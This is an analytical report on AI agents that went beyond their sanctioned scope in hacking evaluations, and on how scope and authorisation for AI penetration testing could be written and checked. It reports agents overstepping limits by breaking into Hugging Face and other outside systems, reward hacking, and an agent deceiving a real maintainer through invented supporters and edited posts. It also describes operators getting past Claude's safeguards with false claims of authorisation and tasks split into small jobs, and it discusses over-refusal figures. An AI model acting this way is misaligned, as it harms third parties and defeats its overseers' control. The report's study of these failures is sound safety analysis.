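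The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which let them work out the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. They did not trust this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had, and would then have had no reason to target Hugging Face.

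### Agents that knew and carried on

METR ran classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood they were doing something unintended. It found plenty of evidence that they did, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

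A few agents did hold back. One worked out that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious datasets, called this malicious activity, and decided to avoid it. A different agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete machines Hugging Face was running. It left the machines alone because of the ethical risk, but went on using its stolen credentials. METR found other small concessions like these and concluded that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. It gives no refusal rate, and its samples were too small for a precise one.

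One agent noticed that the hijacked Modal container held e-mail credentials, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the e-mail, and the first obeyed. The agent that cast the veto objected to sending a researcher an unwanted message, but not to breaking into Hugging Face, which stored the researcher's data. It had the same handle as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got data out of the company's servers.

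One possible explanation is that the agents had learned separate rules about deceiving people and entering computers, and followed only the rule about people under the pressure of the task. The agents also treated each other as entitled to give permission. The first agent asked its peers whether it could write to the dataset's owner. In another transcript, an agent with credentials for a cloud service decided that it was free to see what they opened because nobody on the board had put a hold on them. The board's rules seem to have begun as a way to stop agents interfering with each other's work. Some agents then treated the lack of an objection on the board as authorisation, which none of the other agents had any right to give.

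None of the agents warned Hugging Face or anyone at OpenAI. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human. One of these agents found what it called a "massive real HF security breach artifact", wondered whether it could notify somebody, and concluded that there was no user to tell. Others thought that reporting was not their job. A warning on the morning of 11 July might have prevented most of the damage to Hugging Face, because the agents ran their first command on its servers that afternoon.

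The attack ended when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, not because the agents decided to stop. A large share of them, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same time the day before, at about 01:30. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but does not know what it was.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It blames a habit of cheating that training had rewarded, tasks that no model had ever solved, persistence, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their own goals.

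This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. A model in training is rewarded for completing a task, and it sometimes finds a way to get the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the hidden original and copied it exactly, and the reward it received made the model more likely to do similar things again. In another exercise, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that both cheating and out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased as training went on.

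In both examples the agent crossed a boundary inside OpenAI's own systems, so no outsider was harmed. But a model that learns from such cases is unlikely to treat a stranger's server differently unless something else in its training teaches the difference. Some of the misbehaviour in training had already affected outsiders. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file, and on 26 May other agents used six more to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the activity on 26 May to the July intrusion, but its report says that the research model was trained while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available to agents. That makes the word "rare" hard to accept, because the model had been rewarded for several parts of what happened in July, even if the combination may have been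 unusual.

The evidence about unsolvable tasks is strong. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. METR gives a higher figure, citing ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Both figures can be right because METR calls a task impossible if the specified vulnerability cannot be exploited, while OpenAI counted correct answers, and an agent could sometimes produce a correct flag by another route.

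The effect of persistence is harder to separate from that of difficulty. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on a task, and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. But an agent on an easy task finishes early and has less time to go out of bounds, so some of the apparent effect of impossible tasks may be due to longer runs. OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects. The distinction hardly mattered for Hugging Face, because the agent in that case had an impossible task and also kept trying.

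OpenAI also attributes the influence of other agents to training. It trains its models to divide work among themselves using an official collaboration tool. In some training runs where the tool was switched off, agents learned to leave notes for each other in shared systems instead, and the reward reinforced this. METR heard a similar explanation from an OpenAI researcher, but it had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for this account.

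METR reports that about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them first got data out of its servers, and that within hours more than 90% were. The board gave newcomers working credentials, ready-made tools and the example of hundreds of others, so an agent that might never have found its own way into Hugging Face could join within minutes. Some joined because others assigned them work, but METR classified only 25 of the 100 agents as acting on a direct assignment and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Nearly all had their own interest in the scorer. Most of these agents already wanted to cheat on their own tasks and took only the choice of victim from others, so "goals taken over from other agents" is too simple a description.

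The agents' willingness to help each other also doesn't fit the simplest form of reward hacking, in which an agent cares only about its own score. Several gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the benefit of the board. But many of these volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The volunteers hoped their experiments would give the other agents a better way to cheat.

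METR's findings need some caution. OpenAI set the period under review and could redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When METR asked for a second look at the agent that had altered a Hugging Face repository under a misleading description, the reviewing model suggested that this was less worrying because the message board had approved it. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that agents knew they were out of scope, because METR quotes their reasoning directly, but the percentages for motives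 are much less certain.

### Invented people and a real maintainer

AISI's incident began less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

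| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in fifty if Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such behaviour and every run were independent. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 17 actions are also a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, because most of them came from one long effort by one agent.

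The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve any change. After researching the project's maintainers, it disguised the attack as an ordinary proposal and invented several supporters to urge that it be accepted. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

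A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose. On the fourth day, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

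According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), no real-world harm resulted, to the best of AISI's knowledge. That is reasonable if harm means a compromised system, but the maintainer still had to judge a proposal under pressure from people who did not exist. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person, Out-Law reports.

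AISI's explanation overlaps with OpenAI's. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that nothing within the scope of the task would work. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had not told the agent to avoid social engineering, because it had not thought a model with alignment training would need that instruction.

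### Disregard, doubt or a task with no way out

Uncertainty about whether the setting was real explains very little of what the agents at Hugging Face did. They referred to Hugging Face as a real company with real credentials and real staff. The agent that refused to restart the company's machines and the one that vetoed the e-mail both acted as though real people would be affected. In the PyPI incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to think it was in a simulation.

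The lack of a permitted way to succeed explains much more, including why agents with unsolved tasks filled the message board and probably why they started looking outside their environment at all. But it doesn't explain why they thought failing a test was worse than breaking into a company, when they could have stopped and accepted a failing mark. Anthropic's internal research model did stop in every replay that offered it an exit without a penalty, so whether an agent leaves an impossible task may depend a lot on the penalty for leaving. The agents in ExploitGym believed that an honest submission would fail, and their training had rewarded them for getting round obstacles.

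The remaining explanation is that the agents knew about the boundary and disregarded it. The main objection is that the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic had to withdraw its July judgement after relying too heavily on what its models wrote. In this case, however, the agents' behaviour also supports the explanation. They disguised their change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and sometimes stopped short of an action when they thought it went too far. They could tell where the boundary was but usually gave it less weight than the task. How much weight they gave it varied with the setting. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents in ExploitGym compromised outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. This variation makes the behaviour easier to manage than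 if it were fixed, but the operator chooses the setting and third parties have no say in it.

AISI's case is less clear, because the institute describes the evidence as mixed and cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The edited posts and the planned new identity do not settle the question, since an agent that believed it was playing against simulated people might do the same. But the agent reportedly persisted after learning repeatedly that its targets were real, which makes honest confusion a poor explanation for the later part of the attack. It had no explicit rule against deceiving people and had to infer that boundary, which most people would have done.

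The two incidents call for different remedies. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and similar checks on ExploitGym would probably have kept many of the agents off the message board. Such checks would not have stopped the agents at AISI that already had a permitted solution, and they would do little about an agent that finds several hundred others inside a stranger's system and takes their presence as a reason to join.

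## How is the scope of a cyber operation written, and what does it leave open?

Human security testers, known as penetration testers, dealt with most practical questions about scope long before AI agents took up the work. They put the scope in writing before testing starts, because the same actions without permission would be an intrusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the usual practice in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which recommends a written plan for every test, whatever its size and whoever carries it out. The plan lowers the client's risk of an accident and gives the testers evidence that the client's managers understood and accepted the planned work.

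### What human testers agree in advance

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates the agreement's scope, which covers what the testers will test, from its rules of engagement, which cover how they will test it. NIST uses "rules of engagement" for a document that also permits things the client's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into its systems, but the contents are much the same under both approaches.

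The client first lists the systems that the testers may attack, usually by network address. It adds an exclusion list of systems they must leave alone, such as a critical payroll database. Before the test starts, the testers should check that every public address on the target list belongs to the client, for example by looking up the registered owner. A client may mistype an address or supply one it gave up years ago, and testers who followed the list exactly would then attack someone else's system.

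The client also limits the testers' methods, deciding whether they may crack passwords, how they may obtain them, and whether they may create or change files. NIST asks for prohibitions worded "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". The plan gives the hours of the test, perhaps evenings for a busy live site, and the people to call if something goes wrong. It also lists the addresses the testers will work from, so that the client's administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

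The plan also defines what counts as an incident, when the testers must stop and who can let them resume. Once both sides have signed the plan, the testers may depart from it only with specific permission, normally in writing from the person who signed it.

If a question about scope comes up during the test, the testers are supposed to meet the client's contact and ask. This only works if they notice the question and have someone to ask. An AI agent may take thousands of actions overnight without noticing such questions or having anyone to ask.

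### Why a client cannot consent for other people

A client can sign only for the systems it controls. If some of those systems are on another party's network, NIST says the owner of that network "usually must also consent in writing", and a machine shared by several organisations is a similar case.

Large cloud hosts cannot sign a plan for every customer's test, so they publish standing permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers test their own infrastructure without prior approval if they test only listed services, according to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*. The list in a 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* has eight entries, including rented virtual machines and databases. *Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions*, an answer on the company's re:Post forum, limits the permission to resources that the customer owns.

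Some methods need more than this general permission. A simulated denial-of-service attack floods an application with traffic to see whether it stays up, and that traffic may pass through equipment that other customers rely on. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* allows only firms in AWS's partner network to run these tests. The 2019 wording of AWS's *Penetration Testing* also made customers responsible for any damage their tests caused to AWS "or other AWS customers", so AWS evidently did not treat its own permission as consent from those other customers.

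Suppliers are easier to overlook. The furniture retailer probably has accounts with a payment company as well as the delivery company. It can authorize a tester to use those accounts normally, but not to attack the companies' servers, which may serve thousands of other shops.

The test involves data about the retailer's customers but none of their machines. NIST notes that testers may capture sensitive data that does not belong to the client, and it leaves the handling rules to the client's lawyers. A test run by people therefore normally goes ahead without the customers' consent, with limits on what the testers may read and keep. This is a reasonable compromise, but customers are less well protected than a network's owner, because the owner can refuse.

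### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

If an agent comes across a system that neither the client nor the tester had thought of, that system is out of scope under a list of permitted targets but in scope under a list of forbidden ones. Nobody can list every system on the internet that an agent must leave alone, so using only a forbidden list leaves almost everyone's systems in scope.

Permitted lists and forbidden lists also differ in who is harmed by an omission. If the client leaves one of its own servers off a permitted list, the test may miss a weakness, or the tester has to call and ask, so the client bears the consequences of its own mistake. If somebody leaves a third party's server off a forbidden list, the third party may be attacked because of a document they never saw.

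AWS's policy lists the services that customers may test. Connect, AWS's contact-centre service, is not on the list, and the company's *Load and penetration testing* confirms that customers may not run penetration tests against it at all.

Clients often permit a human tester to test a whole range of addresses, and the exclusion list in the tester's plan removes particular machines from that range. Third parties' systems don't need to be on the list because they were never in the range. The list is therefore not a complete account of what is off limits, though a person or an AI agent could easily mistake it for one.

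NIST's advice on wireless networks is a good example of how to treat an unlisted device. Testers in a client's office may pick up a signal from a device that nobody recognises, which could belong to an intruder, a visitor or the company next door. NIST says organisations should generally concentrate on locating and identifying such devices rather than probing them.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting targets by kind. An agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, would always agree to attack obvious practice targets, and would judge everything else by context. Because the list doesn't depend on addresses, it can protect a hospital that nobody thought to name. Read literally, though, it also stops a hospital from using an agent to test its own network, even with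 everybody's consent. The chemistry wiki falls in the middle class, so the agent would still have to judge from context whether to attack it.

A third way to treat an unlisted system is to make the agent wait for a human's approval. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy for anything neither explicitly approved nor explicitly forbidden. A human tester does something similar by phoning the client. The known drawback is "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start granting them without reading them. An agent that scans thousands of machines in a single run, as one of Anthropic's did, would send far more requests than anyone could consider properly.

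### Two prompts read as scope documents

In the test incidents described above, the prompt was the nearest thing the agents had to a tester's plan.

AISI wrote the more detailed of the two prompts. According to OpenAI, AISI asked the agents to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, and listed the range networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI had also switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, but most of the internet was on neither list. According to its technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents "what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

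AISI meant to let the agents attack the simulated networks but not interact with systems outside them. Putting that rule in the prompt would not quite have worked, because AISI also wanted the agents to download tools, which means interacting with outside systems. It needed a rule about how the agents could use the internet, for example that they could download software but could not open accounts, upload anything or contact anybody.

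GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions fell into this gap. First, it reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network providers. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet, although OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it. Reusing the token is hard to defend, but anyone may register an account. AISI considered the actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and because the task did not require them. Those criteria are sensible, but the agents' instructions did not include them.

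Anthropic's prompt described a simulation without internet access and put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Read as a scope document, it permits an attack on anything within reach. That is fine on a sealed range, where everything within reach belongs to the exercise, and an evaluator who wants to measure a model's ingenuity has good reason not to prescribe a route. But Anthropic was relying on the statement that there was no internet access as a boundary, and that statement did not prohibit using it. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open.

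Anthropic now thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in and out of scope. That is plausible in general, but in two of the incidents the list of systems would have had to be written carefully. In one, the fictional company shared its name with a real domain, so a list that identified the target by name could have led Claude to the real domain. NIST wants excluded systems identified at least by address and preferably also by name, which would be wise for targets too. In the other incident, a document inside the range told the fictional company's new developers to install a package from the public registry PyPI. An agent that published that package could claim to be attacking only the company it had permission to attack.

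### A two-part rule for scope

The PyPI case needs a rule that covers effects as well as targets. A simple one is that an action is in scope only if its target is authorised and every party it foreseeably affects has consented. For an action $a$ with target $t$,

$$\text{InScope}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Auth}(t,a) \;\wedge\; \forall p \in F(a):\ \text{Consent}(p,a)$$

$\text{Auth}(t,a)$ means that someone entitled to permit this action on this target has done so. $F(a)$ is the set of parties a careful tester would expect the action to affect, given what the tester knows beforehand. Both conditions must hold, as must any limits on methods and hours.

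$F(a)$ has to include people the tester cannot name, such as "whoever installs this package". Otherwise, the less the tester knew about an action's victims, the easier the action would be to justify. Consent can be implied as well as signed. The operator of a public website has invited ordinary visits, so an agent may download a tool from it but may not flood it with requests.

In another version of the furniture retailer's test, the target list has one server, a copy of the web shop with invented customers in its database. It runs on a machine whose hosting provider allows such tests. The agent has to reach the database, and it considers four actions.

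| Action | Permission for the target? | Consent from everyone foreseeably affected? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the listed server | Yes | Yes, from the retailer and the host | Yes |
| Attack a kitchen fitter that trades under the same name | No | No | No |
| Use a password found in the shop's files to log in to the delivery company's server | No | No | No |
| Publish a malicious package on a public registry, expecting the listed server to install it | Yes, if the listed server is the target | No, because anyone may install it | No |

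The first action passes partly because the customers are invented. If the database held real records, reading them would affect people who had not agreed to the test. In that case, the tester could plant a dummy record and have the agent retrieve only that record.

The kitchen fitter does not meet the first condition if the list identifies the server by address. The delivery company does not meet it either, but it would if the password opened only the retailer's own account with the company.

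A target list on its own would allow the fourth action, because the agent means to attack the listed server and uses the package only to reach it. The registry is arguably a target too, and nobody listed it. But suppose its operators agree to take part and the retailer adds them to the list. Permission then covers every target, yet the package still runs on the machine of anyone who installs it before it is taken down. In the case of Mythos 5's package, Anthropic says the model did not know of the security company whose credentials it collected, so no list of its intended targets would have contained that company.

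The rule allows a safe version of the same test, in which the tester sets up a private registry that only the listed server uses. Nobody outside the agreement can then install the package.

The rule's weak point is the word "foreseeably". Mythos 5's own reasoning shows that the harm from its package was foreseeable. But a gentle test of one shop's site may knock out a neighbour's site through a fault in the host's equipment that no one knew about. The rule counts that test as in scope, even though it harmed a third party. Reading "foreseeably" to cover every conceivable effect would forbid penetration testing altogether, since NIST says that experienced testers can reduce the risk of damage but never eliminate it.

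### Scope that software can check

A person cannot apply the rule to every action of a fast agent, so South and colleagues want the limits written in a form that ordinary software can check. They distinguish resource scoping, which specifies the systems, files and tools an agent may use or change, from task scoping, which specifies what it may do, such as drafting a financial report.

Resources are much easier to write down. Several formal languages for permissions already exist, and a conventional program can enforce rules written in them without relying on a language model to interpret them. For the retailer's test, such a policy might give the server's address, the permitted hours and an expiry date. It could also let the agent read from the public registry but not write to it, which would stop the agent from publishing the malicious package but still allow downloads. But whoever writes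 the policy has to anticipate the package to include that rule. The policies also grow long in complicated environments and need rewriting for each new one, and a task such as "find a route to the database" does not break down into a fixed set of permitted operations.

South and colleagues therefore propose letting people state limits in plain language, having a language model translate them into formal rules, and asking the person to check the result. In their example, a user lets an agent into the folders for one project but not into the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies access to a folder called "financials2023". They use the example to show that the method works, but it also shows how such a list goes out of date. A folder for 2024 might be on neither the allowed list nor the denied list, and the default would then determine whether the agent could open it. South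 and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can fall behind as circumstances change, and that reviewers may miss subtle errors in translation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, test agents with a different format, an "authorization contract" that consists of an instruction, criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that would exceed the authorisation. In one case, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error but not post there, a distinction between reading and writing that AISI's prompt lacked. The format makes overreach easy to score, but the list comes from cases that people have already seen, so, like any list of forbidden actions, it can miss new kinds of overreach.

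### Proving who gave permission, and for what

A checkable policy is of little use if anyone can write one. South and colleagues' main proposal, authenticated delegation, lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website through their account with another. The user first logs in to an identity provider, which vouches for who they are, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to the identities of both user and agent and can include the agent's goal, its limits and an expiry date. A service checks the token before letting the agent in.

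This would help with the found password, because if the delivery company required a token from every agent, an agent with only a password could not get in. South and colleagues' scheme could also stop agents from treating each other's silence as permission, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that takes on work from another restates the limits in a structured form, and the user or the first agent approves them. The limits must still fit within what the user originally allowed.

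The scheme does less against a break-in, because an agent that enters through a security flaw never has to show a token for its victim to check. Even when agents show tokens, South and colleagues accept that the limits may depend on the outside party enforcing them, and the chemistry teacher is unlikely to install the necessary software. They also suggest that websites could use robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated visitors, to direct agents to a separate entrance. This would let third parties set their own terms with little effort, but South and colleagues note that agents don't have to follow the file.

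A valid token shows that the user gave the agent a task, but not that the user had any right over the target. Anyone with an account at an identity provider could sign a genuine delegation to attack somebody else's server.

Proof of ownership is meant to close that gap. Human testers look up who has registered an address, as NIST recommends. A stronger check asks the client to publish a code, chosen by the tester, on the website or in the domain's technical records, which a stranger normally cannot do. This check would have caught the clash of names in Irregular's exercise, because the exercise's designers could not have put a code on the real company's domain. But it proves only control, not ownership, so an intruder who has taken over a website can pass it too. It also doesn't cover the hosting company's machine that the website runs on. Cloud addresses pass from one customer to another,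 so the result may be out of date within days.

Jones and colleagues want the agent to do some of the checking itself, by examining a system's security certificates and the content of its pages before judging it as a target. They point out that agents often rely on the address alone, which can mislead them. A tester may run a private practice copy under a famous site's address, and an address that looks like the user's own computer may lead to a stranger's live server. The advice is sound, but Mythos 5 made checks of this kind and misread the results.

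Better inspection would tell the agent what a system is, but not whether the agent is authorized to test it. Jones and colleagues write that agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization", and a user who claims to be the target's security engineer may be lying. Human testers can face similar doubts from employees who find them at work. NIST suggests that testers carry a short letter stating what they may do and naming a contact in the client's security team whom the employee can call. An agent could check a user's claim in a similar way only if its operator gave it a way to reach the system's owner, using contact details that did not come from that user.

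## What should a model do when its user points it at someone else's system?

Anyone who wants to use an AI agent against a stranger can tell it that the stranger has agreed to a test. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group had done this with Claude to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Claude would have had to refuse the task to protect these organisations, because the group had chosen them deliberately and staying within the task would not have kept them safe.

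### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002 as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number or name any victims.

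The operators built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. These copies surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. They made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary of the same title. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

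Many safety proposals rely on a human to approve an agent's riskier steps. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people did approve such steps, but this did not protect the victims because those people wanted the intrusions to succeed.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators had to deceive it. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Each copy also received only its own job, which looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

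There are good reasons to doubt parts of this account. The 13-page report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let other security teams look for the same intruders. The summary states with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the group, but neither document gives the evidence. Anthropic bases the 80–90% figure on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it counted. The summary also overstates the figure as "80-90% of the campaign", which would include choosing the targets and building the system, work that people did.

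The summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, but the error was large, and Anthropic had used the figure as evidence of autonomy. Claude's own records are also unreliable, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

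These doubts are mostly about how autonomous and how successful Claude was, both of which a company that sells Claude may be tempted to exaggerate. They apply much less to the operators' cover story, because Anthropic gains nothing by admitting that a false claim of authorisation got past Claude's training.

### What OpenAI's rules offer outsiders

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The ranking does not include third parties. Web pages and files that the model reads have no authority by default, which helps protect users from planted instructions. But this also means that a notice forbidding access to a third party's website does not bind the model as an instruction.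 The model should still treat the notice as information, because it shows that the owner has not agreed to the access.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the two main rules for agents to September 2025. Under the first, the model must stay within a scope agreed with the user and may not hack, deceive or acquire resources "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". Those instructions come from OpenAI, the business or the user, not from the target's owner. If the furniture retailer's tester told the model to attack the delivery company, that would count as authorisation under this rule.

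The second rule concerns side effects. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details that its instructions leave out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The model should prefer easily reversed methods that cause little disruption to users "as well as non-users". It should also assume that its side effects will be real, even if it is probably in a simulation, unless it is explicitly instructed otherwise. A rule like this is a sensible response to the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package. But the exception might still have let Mythos 5 publish the package, since Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it was in a simulation.

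The model should also act within the law, and users cannot override this rule. An attack on the delivery company would usually be illegal, so the model should refuse if it knows that the company has not agreed to it. The rule does not protect the company if the model believes a user who claims that the company has agreed.

OpenAI also limits what the model may do for a victim. The model can refuse to take part in an attack, but it must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", which rules out reporting the user on its own initiative. A reasonable argument for this limit is that a model that often misjudges authorisation would also report honest testers. OpenAI does monitor for misuse. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, though a break-in at a furniture shop probably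 would not qualify.

These commitments apply to models that OpenAI deploys publicly. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that models without the usual restrictions can be useful for safety testing, so Hugging Face could not rely on the Spec to restrain the internal research model that went on to attack the company. OpenAI later reorganised the Spec, on 29 October 2026, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and revised the guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

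Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contains no comparable rule, only the general statement that Claude's training discourages harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues print a more informative example, in which a user claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asked Claude Code to test a new login page. Claude Code refused because such tests need "formal authorization from the asset owner" and it could not verify that the user had any.

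OpenAI's rule on scope and Claude Code's refusal both require authorisation for hacking, but from different parties. The rule accepts it from the model's principals, whereas Claude Code required it from the system's owner, which is much better for third parties. But a single refusal doesn't establish a policy, and GTG-1002 had already got Claude Code to help by telling a similar story.

### The verification problem

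An honest tester and a spy can send a model the same request. Asking for proof of authorisation does not solve the problem, because an attacker could easily forge it. When Jones and colleagues asked models why they had helped, Claude Opus 4.5 apologised and asked for such proof. Models may also supply an innocent explanation themselves. In one set of tests, 69% of their justifications cited defensive purposes that the user had not mentioned.

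Since the model cannot tell these users apart, it has to treat them alike. Let $q$ be the share of a given kind of request that comes from authorised testers, $B$ the benefit of helping one of them, and $H$ the harm that the model's help adds when the user is an attacker. Helping does more good than harm on average only if

$$qB > (1-q)H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

If $H$ is 1,000 times as large as $B$, more than 99.9% of these users must be honest. If $H$ and $B$ are equal, just over half is enough. Nobody knows the real values, and $q$ will change because attackers copy any story that works. The average also doesn't show that the benefit goes mainly to the tester and the client, while a stranger suffers the harm and may get nothing in return.

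Refusing everything amounts to assuming that nobody is honest. Jones and colleagues measure what this costs a legitimate tester with a utility score,

$$U = P(1-R),$$

where $P$ is the share of harmless practice exercises that an agent solves and $R$ is the share it refuses when the same practice pages appear under a real organisation's address. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every one, so their utility was zero however skilled they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, but mainly because it rarely refused anything, which would make it just as useful to an attacker. (All of these models are now fairly old.)

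Refusals can hurt third parties too. The retailer's customers are better off if an honest tester finds a weakness before a criminal does, so a model that refuses to help the tester may leave the customers' data exposed.

GTG-1002's method of splitting its attacks into small jobs makes the problem harder. Most people who ask a model to check whether a password works or to summarise a database probably have a good reason, so $q$ is high for each job. The harmful purpose appears only when someone looks at the jobs together. A developer can do this by watching an account over time. Anthropic caught the group in roughly this way, but by then several intrusions had succeeded.

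### Sorting targets into red, yellow and green

Jones and colleagues propose sorting targets by kind instead of applying one policy to every request. Red targets are those in the four sectors that an agent must never attack, green targets are obvious practice targets, and yellow targets are everything else. $H$ could be enormous for red targets, where an attack could cause immediate physical harm or widespread disruption, and should be close to zero for green ones.

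| Target | Class | What an honest tester gets | What third parties get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's patient records | Red | A refusal, even if the hospital ordered the test | Patients are safe from this agent, but the hospital may miss a weakness |
| A toy server built for practice | Green | Help | No harm, if the server is isolated and the user controls it |
| The furniture retailer's web shop | Yellow | Help, if the context convinces the agent | Protection, unless a false claim convinces the agent |

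The refusal at the hospital is defensible while no one can check the user's claim, because a mistaken attack could delay treatment and the hospital can still hire human testers. The refusal becomes harder to defend if agents get much better than people at finding weaknesses, because hospitals would then be among the few organisations unable to use the best testers.

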